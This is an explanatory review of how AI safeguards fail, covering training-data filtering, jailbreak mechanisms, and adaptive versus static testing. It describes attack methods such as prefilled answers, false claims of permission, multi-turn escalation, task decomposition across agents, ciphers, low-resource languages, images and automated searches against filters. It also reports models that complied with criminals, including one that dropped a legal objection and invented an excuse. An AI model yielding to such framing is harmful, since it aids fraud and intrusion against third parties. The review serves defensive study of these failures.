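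The barrier is still modest in absolute terms. The full fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and anyone equipped for a short run could afford a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues argue that obtaining good material would be harder. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not measure how much material an attacker would need.

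A more immediate weakness is that filtered models can still use information supplied from outside. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about risky biology and had the models answer either from memory or with a relevant passage provided. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. The researchers observe that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. This limits the danger when the answer is a single fact, but it is less reassuring when the user needs help combining many documents into a plan, which the test did not cover.

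A provider that keeps its parameters private could make use of the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the sensitive knowledge, then connecting it to a specialist database only for trusted users. Vetted biologists would get the information they need, and there would be much less for anyone else to extract with a jailbreak.

Filtering training data also seems to work for removing knowledge but not harmful tendencies. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents that can be removed, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. They also added deliberately false biology to the training data, but this worked no better than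 filtering alone. All their models were small by current standards, and they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the idea to hacking in a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The open-weight model has about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Refusals had not been enough in its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

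Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and from its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). To measure the effect, Moonshot trained a similar version with the material left in and tested how well each could exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

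| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it still scored 47.7 percentage points higher than K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without the cuts, so they prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. One likely reason is that Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, and much of the ability to understand and repair complex software can also be used to break it. Risky biology may be easier to isolate because more of it consists of specific facts.

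The cuts may also have had less effect because they came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, not as a new model trained from scratch. Removing material from the later training cannot erase what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start.

By Moonshot's own measure, the cuts still achieved their stated aim. The uncut version would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, but the released one is slightly worse, so releasing it gave attackers little they could not already download. This standard is modest because it allows more hacking ability each time another company releases a stronger open model.

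Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking training did not make its refusals harder to bypass. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The missing training still limits how good its help with hacking can be. Moonshot announced no such cuts for chemistry or biology, and it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

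## How do users get past the guardrails?

Most people who use a commercial chatbot cannot retrain it or write the opening of its answer, so they have to jailbreak it through the messages they send. Providers patch individual tricks and users find new ones, but most tricks exploit a few lasting weaknesses in how models learn to refuse and in what each filter can read.

### Two failures of refusal training

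In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes. They called the first "competing objectives". Training rewards a chatbot for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and avoiding harm, and a user can make these aims conflict. The chatbot may comply with a harmful request if refusing would mean disobeying an otherwise ordinary instruction.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns a very wide range of skills from its original training data, including rare languages, codes and odd formats, while refusal training covers far fewer situations. Outside those situations, the model may still interpret a harmful request correctly, but it has not learned to refuse it.

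The researchers tried about 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red-teaming. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. Control experiments supported the first explanation. One method, which dictated how the answer had to begin, worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4, but on 6% when the researchers changed the required opening to a neutral greeting.

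A comparison of two OpenAI models supported the second explanation. GPT-4 could read requests written in a standard computer encoding, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mainly because it could seldom understand the requests.

Wei and his co-authors concluded that scaling up models would not fix either failure. The conflict between aims comes from what the training rewards, and a more capable model has more skills that safety training must cover. Training against particular tricks also has limits. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play jailbreak in the test, but it also refused a harmless question asked in the same way, and other methods still worked on it.

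Those models are long obsolete, but recent work still finds the second failure. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) provides evidence of it using compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model may resist individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the idea by classifying jailbreaks by the domains of language that a model's training covered.

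The most direct evidence comes from the internal activations of open models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with little training data than in languages with plenty, although their activations often still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model made in China, adding a pattern of activations taken from the well-covered languages restored the refusals. The model's ability to recognise harm had carried over to the languages with little data without its tendency to refuse.

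The first failure is harder to fix through training because a useful chatbot has to give weight to what users say about themselves. The clearest recent examples come from criminals' own conversations.

### Claims that nobody checks

A model that has learned to help security testers will tend to help someone who claims to be one, and neither the model nor a filter can check the claim.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* (August 2026) shows how far such claims can go. Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, analysed prompt logs and other files from people using AI for hacking, fraud and searching for vulnerabilities. The files came from computers running programming tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The hackers had accidentally exposed them online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

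Talos found that most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Some users said they owned the target. Others described a live system as part of a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. One fraudster wrote a claim of permission into the tool's long-term memory, where it applied to every later session.

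In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail system asked a model whether his plan was legal. Without help, the model correctly objected that the recipients had never signed up for his service and that the proposed subject line was deceptive. He replied in one sentence, with no evidence, that the recipients were old users of his site. The model then dropped its objection and invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

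Refusals sometimes held. Several models required a link to a bug bounty programme or written authorisation, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website without such proof. But in other conversations the same user got help with password attacks by saying the site was his. Another user was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and the model supplied the basic version before it began to refuse. A third gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to an uncensored one.

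Talos describes its collection as significant but gives no number of logs or users, so nobody can calculate a success rate from "most of the time". People who leave their logs exposed may also be more careless than other criminals. The tools were for programming, so the findings are weak evidence about requests involving biology or self-harm. Some of the users may have been telling the truth, and helping an authorised tester is not a guardrail failure. Talos judged that one user was probably a legitimate researcher working within a real bug bounty programme, and in other cases it could not tell.

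Even so, the logs are good evidence that many offenders needed nothing cleverer than a false claim. A better text classifier can only partly solve this. It can help with requests framed as fiction, because working instructions for a weapon are dangerous even when a character in a novel recites them. Checking a user's claim to have permission requires evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user controls the website, or vetting like Anthropic's for access to its Mythos models.

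### Meaning spread over a conversation

A guardrail that judges one message at a time can miss a purpose that becomes clear only over several messages. Each answer also becomes part of the text the model continues, so a small concession can make the next one more likely.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models with sustained attempts to obtain two kinds of harmful content. Nearly all responses to the first message were safe, but the share fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. The study is small, but its result agrees with earlier work. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to talk to models protected by four defences. Automated single-message attacks had never succeeded against one of these defences in its developers' tests, but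 the red-teamers got past it on 70.4% of the harmful tasks. Successful attempts took about 15 minutes on average. The two results come from different set-ups, and skilled people might have done better than the automated attacks even with a single message.

The remedy is to reassess the whole conversation as it develops. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tested models on conversations about images in which the harmful intent appeared only after several turns. Many models answered the early, harmless questions properly but did not adjust when the harmful intent appeared. In the examples its researchers examined closely, only Claude Opus 4.5 consistently refused and explained why once the intent was clear.

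Training can make models better at resisting attacks that escalate gradually. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) retrained models to structure their reasoning differently before they answer. Under such an attack, the original models gave harmful responses 52.5% of the time, and the retrained models did so 15% of the time. Models trained with two other safety methods gave harmful responses 32.5% and 22.5% of the time. The retrained models typically refused when the conversation began to turn harmful, before the final request.

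Filters can also read more than one message. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, and a session monitor reads the whole session. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied users who ask an image generator for a series of pictures that are harmless separately but tell a hateful story together. A session monitor caught a high proportion of these series while rarely flagging harmless stories. Session monitoring works only where the provider keeps the full session. The study also found that newer generators completed more of the hateful stories than older ones, partly because they followed instructions better, as Wei and his co-authors would have predicted.

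### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Users can get past a filter by splitting some prohibited tasks into questions that are each acceptable and that honest people also ask. Judging single requests more accurately can't prevent this, because nothing is wrong with any single question.

Talos studied Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that ran attacks without human supervision. Its makers divided each attack among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and described the steps in neutral terms. No agent had the whole plan, so no single task looked like an attack. The operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

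A provider can respond by grouping all of an attacker's requests, so that it can refuse the one that would complete the task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) analyses what happens when the grouping is imperfect. If the provider splits one attacker's history in two, the attack may pass. The provider may also merge the histories of unrelated people and block them because their innocent questions look dangerous together.

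An attacker can cause the first error on purpose by using several accounts that the provider cannot connect. The paper calculates the best available trade-off between security and false positives when the attacker has one attempt, and shows that the favourable part of that trade-off disappears when the attacker can retry with feedback. Linking requests therefore works best where it is hard to obtain many accounts. Stricter identity checks would help, but every honest user would have to give up some privacy.

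### Disguised wording

Users can also hide a request by replacing sensitive words, encoding the text or scattering fragments of it through something harmless. A trained classifier may miss the request if its training examples did not include the disguise, and refusal training fails for the same reason.

Wei and his co-authors argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter cannot recognise a request it cannot decode. This conflicts with the aim of keeping filters small so that they use little compute. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. The separate classifier in Anthropic's 2026 filter design is a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5.

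A filter can sometimes block a coded message without decoding it. Developers can train it to treat codes themselves as suspicious, as Anthropic does, but it may then block puzzles and legitimate encoded data. A probe can also help, because it reads the activations of the model that does the decoding. Neutral wording like that used in Hephaestus is harder for either method to catch, because it contains no code and each instruction may be harmless as written.

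### Less-covered languages

Translating a request into a language with little training data was once a dependable way to exploit mismatched generalisation, but it now works less regularly. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Many configurations were the same model with different settings for randomness. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as older research would suggest. But 22 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 of Grok's. Across those 16, harmful requests succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the question explained very little of the difference.

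*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a test of two older open-weight models by government institutes, found that the models were, as is usual, slightly less safe in other languages than in English. Safety results for the nine other languages stayed within about 10–15% of those for English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest category. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

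The wording of a test also affects its results. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate English jailbreaks into Korean for *ROK-FORTRESS*, and models gave less harmful content in Korean. When the researchers removed the jailbreak wording and left only the plain request, the difference shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Models probably seemed safer in Korean partly because the jailbreaks had been written to work in English.

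A model can also look safe because it handles a language poorly. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that a garbled answer in an African language can pass for a refusal. The researchers trained small filters, with 270 million parameters each, on examples in English and African languages. These filters are a cheap remedy for an operator that serves those languages, but they still performed better in English.

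### Images

A harmless sentence can become a harmful request when it is paired with an image that shows what the sentence refers to. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that a model responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harmful part was in the text, but only 53.3% of the time when it was in the image.

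The researchers then examined 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. In 37% of them, the answer ignored the dangerous object in the picture. In the other 63%, the model took account of the object but did not treat it as a reason for caution. For example, it identified a gun and then gave advice on changing its parts. In most of the failures, then, the model could interpret the image, but the image did not trigger the refusal that equivalent words would have triggered.

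Their remedy resembles the one for languages. They compared the model's activations for harmful text, which it refused, with those for harmful combinations of text and image, which it answered. Adding a refined version of the difference made the model safer with images and kept it useful for ordinary tasks. *COMIC* (2026) proposes identifying, before the model answers, what the user wants to do and to which object in the picture, because judging the image and text only as a whole can miss that connection.

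Making a filter more suspicious of images is a poor substitute for making it better at recognizing harm. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested filters on harmless requests that shared phrasing with known image jailbreaks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of them. When the researchers replaced all the harmful content with meaningless filler, one small model still flagged 87% of the inputs on average, so it was evidently reacting to something other than harm.

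*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that, in early 2026, models handled encoded content more safely in an image than in text. By August that advantage had disappeared, probably because providers had updated their models.

### What disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a request and disguise its answer has a harder job than one that can answer plainly, and it makes more mistakes. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and defined it as

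jailbreak tax = (accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

The tax would be hard to measure on weapons questions because few people can judge the answers. The researchers instead made models refuse mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models. In mathematics, the tax reached 92% for one method, while another method that got past the refusals about as well had almost no tax.

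Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4. Its score on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first disguise and to 49% with the second, relative drops of 56% and 34%. The real losses are larger, because the questions have four options and guessing alone would score about 25%. The first disguise removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

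Wrong answers offer some protection, especially against beginners, who may not recognize them. An expert can check the answers and ask again, or look for a disguise that leads to fewer wrong ones.

More capable models also lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. On all five tests, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get better answers by jailbreaking a newer model than by using an older one without a jailbreak.

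A jailbreak is useful only if it also gets past the filter, so Zhu and colleagues measured both jailbreak success and filter evasion on the three models that Anthropic protected with its classifiers.

| Type of jailbreak | Share of harmful exchanges that passed the filter | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Best hand-written attack on the classifier | 84% on two of the models | 10–14% |
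| Automated search for text that misleads the classifier | 92–100% | Under 5% |

Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the filter. To evade it with a cipher, the attacker had to give up much of the model's ability. The automated attack avoided this trade-off because it left the question itself readable.

The tax remains higher for work that needs long reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the test that depended most on reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended mainly on recall. Small losses can also accumulate. If a disguise lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 92%, the chance of getting ten in a row right falls from about 82% to 43%. In a preliminary experiment with Opus 4.6 working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

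Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. It also gives little protection against the methods in Talos's logs. Jailbreaks that use role play and similar framing, without ciphers, reduce the newer Claude models' accuracy by less than 10%, and a plain false claim of permission gives the model nothing to decode.

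## Why do defences that pass their tests fail against people who adapt?

Many developers test a defence only with static tests, in which they run a fixed set of attacks written before the defence was known. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, for which an attack obtains the forbidden content. An adaptive attacker studies the defence first and changes the attack in response. In Anthropic's study of jailbroken Claude models, the jailbreak that most often evaded the filters came from an automated search aimed at those filters, so no list written beforehand could have included it.

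### Averages and worst cases

Let s(a, D) be the probability that attack a succeeds against defence D. A static test with n old attacks measures their average:

static result = [s(a₁, D) + s(a₂, D) + … + s(aₙ, D)] / n

Security against a determined attacker depends on the maximum:

worst case = max s(a, D)

where a ranges over every attack that the attacker can find with the time and money available.

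Suppose a defence always stops nine of the ten attacks on a list, but the tenth succeeds half the time. The static result, averaged across all ten, is a 5% success rate. An attacker who discovers the weak spot will use only the tenth attack and succeed 50% of the time. An attack missing from the list might succeed even more often, and the static result would still be 5%.

Developers act before attackers do, which widens the gap between a defence's test results and its performance against people who adapt. Developers choose the defence with existing attacks in mind, and often train it on them, so it tends to do unusually well against those attacks. Attackers then choose an attack to suit the finished defence. Developers can update the defence, but attackers can adapt to the update too.

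Static tests that draw on a good list of known tricks still show how a defence would fare against casual rule-breakers, but they are a poor guide to how it would fare against people who keep trying.

### A thousand tries

A very low success rate per try gives little protection if trying again is cheap. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in K tries is

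P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.001 and K = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. About 3,000 tries raise it to 95%. If a defence makes each try ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. That seriously hinders someone typing by hand, but a script can make the extra tries with little difficulty.

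Similar arithmetic applies to a provider whose users each ask only once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a deployed model will receive at least one query above a chosen level of risk. If one query in 100,000 is that risky, the chance of at least one among 100,000 queries is again about 63%. Such forecasts assume that future queries will resemble past ones, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model.

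Real attacks can succeed faster or more slowly than the formula predicts. They succeed more slowly when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of all forbidden requests succeed on 0.2% of tries and the other half never succeed. The average is still 0.1% per try, but 1,000 tries at each request will succeed on only about 43% of the requests, and no number of tries will succeed on more than 50%.

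Automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments show how large the difference can be, according to figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's system card for the model.

| Tries | Measured success rate | Rate if tries were independent and equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this pattern using data from repeated attempts to jailbreak several models with 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. But for most of the models, the average success rate over all requests, S, rose more slowly:

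−ln S ≈ a × K^(−b)

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. If b is 0.5, for example, the attacker needs four times as many tries to raise S from 37% to 61%. A few requests have an extremely low chance of success per try, which holds the average down. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attack eventually worked on every request, leaving none to slow the rise.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow this formula exactly, but it also attributes the curve to some requests being harder than others. Either way, testers cannot work out the success rate at 1,000 tries from the rate at one try. They have to make many tries, or at least measure how much the difficulty varies between requests.

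### What attackers learn between tries

Attacks can also succeed faster than the formula predicts, because an attacker learns from each failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark for an ICML machine learning workshop, measured this with three models that attacked and defended in every combination. In each of 21 scenarios, the defending model had a job to do and a rule to keep. In one, it reviewed conference submissions and had to reject a paper whose scores were too low, while the attacker controlled the paper's rebuttal to its reviewers.

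The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies. The defender started afresh each round, as a chatbot does in a new conversation. The three models completed 945 such contests.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All three | All three, if rounds were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
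| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 4.7% |

All three models would have looked almost perfectly safe in a test that stopped after the first round. Jain and colleagues reported slightly higher 15-round figures (8.3–19.0%) in their conference abstract and later rescored the battles.

The last column is rough because it rests on only three first-round successes. A separate experiment gives better evidence that attackers learn. With 15 attempts each, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they could not.

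Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment, attackers won 57.4% of battles against defenders that started afresh and 31.5% against defenders that remembered earlier rounds. The rate fell to 14.8% when the researchers also told the attackers that the defender would remember. A provider gets this benefit only while the attacker stays in one conversation.

The researchers also replayed 62 successful series of attacks unchanged. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials against the model they originally beat, but in only 12% against the other two models. This helps explain why static tests make a new defence look stronger than it is. Many attacks from an old list worked because they suited a particular target, so their failure against a different one is weak evidence that it would withstand attacks designed for it.

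The benchmark probably overstates how much extra rounds help attackers in general, because its designers revised scenarios partly so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. It also mostly covers prompt injection and leaked data, not requests for dangerous information. However, the success rate was still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing power.

### Twelve published defences

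The broadest evidence against static testing comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The researchers attacked 12 recent defences, using methods tuned to each one. The originally reported attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate once attackers adapted |
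|---|---|---|
| Extra or optimised instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or higher |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or higher for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

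Prompt injections from a standard test set reportedly succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. When researchers used a search program that revised its attacks in response to the results, the success rate rose to 96% on the same kind of task. Training on known attacks had taught the model to resist little beyond those attacks.

The researchers used several kinds of attack, including reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In each, the attacker repeatedly tries an attack, sees how well it does and revises it. A defence that withstands an automated attack may still fail against people. On 29 scenarios that both groups attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all 29. The best individual who tried all of them succeeded in 75%.

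Some of the defences did make attacks harder. In one challenge, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. The formula for repeated tries still gives an attacker an even chance of success after about 170 submissions. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, raised the typical number of queries before the first success against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46. But it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 74% to 39%, which few operators would accept.

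The study has several limits. The researchers tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten defences against prompt injection. They gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the results do not rank them. The results also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the automated search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases, depending on the defence.

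The researchers did not test one promising group of defences. In "plan-then-execute" designs, an AI agent decides what actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected instruction cannot add actions. The researchers left these out because the design itself would have blocked their attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but they show that the study's result does not extend to every defence.

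Later work supports both the main finding and this exception. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, among others, on a small open model. Defences that had done well in static tests let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, although the researchers ran those attacks on only 40 cases, chosen for their vulnerability.

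*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract hidden secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked the outgoing text, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Software can search for a known password, but help with building a weapon has no fixed wording to search for. This result is therefore encouraging for operators protecting particular secrets, but much less so for providers trying to block a whole subject.

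### The same gap in jailbreaks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested static and adaptive jailbreaks on recent Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. A jailbreak counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful.

The static attacks disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as codes and stock role play. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. In the most effective adaptive attack, another model wrote several versions of a request, kept the promising ones and revised them after seeing the replies. This attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5.

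These figures overstate the difference, because the static rate counts each disguise as a separate attempt, while the adaptive rate counts each request once, however many versions the attacker tried. But even if every static success involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% to Fable 5. The adaptive attack therefore succeeded on at least 8 times as many requests to Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many to Fable 5.

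On the later Fable 5.1, rewriting each request once in a persuasive style succeeded 7.6% of the time even without feedback, compared with 8.8% for the adaptive attack. New wording can therefore defeat a model that resists every familiar template. Most adaptive successes came within the first one or two rounds of revision, with diminishing returns after that. This differs from the steadier rise in Jain and colleagues' benchmark, perhaps because Franco's attacker tried several versions in each round.

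Franco did not test the protection that a deployed product's system prompt, output filters and monitoring add, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary users of Claude. They do show that the gap between results on static and adaptive tests persists in recent, heavily trained models.

### A cheap search on protected accounts

Deployed filters can fail against adaptive attacks too. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated search got past leading filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. For each filter, the search took more than 600,000 queries and cost a few hundred dollars.

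An ordinary customer would have struggled to do the same. The Institute worked on accounts exempt from bans, and it acknowledges that repeated flags would probably have closed a standard account. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. The Institute told both companies before publishing, and both added countermeasures.

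The few hundred dollars therefore leave out the largest costs, which are skilled work and access to accounts. If a filter flagged half of 660,000 queries and the provider closed each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. A provider can also detect large numbers of flagged queries, which is why the Institute recommends batch-level monitoring, a search for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

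These obstacles make the attack much less practical, but they do not show that the filters themselves would have withstood it. An attacker also needs to complete the search only once, and can then share the jailbreak until the provider notices and responds.

### What a fair test must state

A success rate means little unless the testers state how much the attacker knew. Security researchers conventionally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, since designs leak and products can be studied. The automated search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time without information about it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew its design.

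Testers should also report how much money, computing power and skilled labour the attacker had. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit these resources, so their results cannot show which defences would still stop a hobbyist.

The number of tries can even change which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on Vicuna, an older open model. Under the original settings, an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request could use up to 25 answers per request, while one based on a fictional scenario could use only one. The rewriting attack won by 32 percentage points. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five answers, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. They also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

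Repeating a harmful request can get a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2. It gave no harmful answers when they tried each request once. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, half of the requests got at least one answer that a judging model rated as harmful.

That result depends on the judge, so testers must describe the judge as well. A simpler method, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, put the figure at 100%. The gap was even wider for attacks that translated requests into less common languages, which succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the simpler method and 2.7% according to the model judge. Many of the Vicuna answers that the simpler method counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

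A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, there is about a 63% chance that 100 harmless answers will include at least one false success. Someone therefore needs to read the apparent successes before they are reported.

Finally, the testers must say whether the provider could ban the attacker, and whether a banned attacker could return with a new account. A useful report might state that ten experienced testers knew the filter's design and had 40 hours and $1,000 each. It might add that they could make up to 1,000 tries per request on ordinary accounts, could not replace any that were banned, and obtained usable answers to 3 of 100 requests, as judged by two specialists. A provider worried about attackers with more money or thousands of accounts would then know that it needed another test.

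## Do filters catch harmful requests of a kind they have not seen?

A request can be new to a filter in two ways. It may use unfamiliar wording to ask for something the filter's policy already forbids, for example by asking for explosives in classical Chinese. Or it may ask in ordinary words for something harmful that the policy doesn't mention. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, call the first kind "novel in form" and the second "novel in content". Filters catch some requests of the first kind, but they are not set up to catch the second kind until someone extends the policy.

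### New words and new harms

A trained classifier can catch new wording because the language model inside it produces similar activations for texts with similar meanings. Two requests for the same poison can therefore get similar scores even if they share few words. This fails when the classifier cannot decode the wording, as with some ciphers. It also fails when the harmful training examples all had some surface feature, such as openly violent language, that the new request lacks.

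Similarity of meaning helps much less when the kind of harm is new. Suppose the developers of a bank's filter never thought about gambling. None of their training examples label betting advice as harmful, and some may label it harmless. When the filter approves a request for a betting system, it is applying the policy it learned. Their tests will not expose the gap either, because the test questions come from the same policy. Ming and colleagues report that developers learn of such gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests the filter let through.

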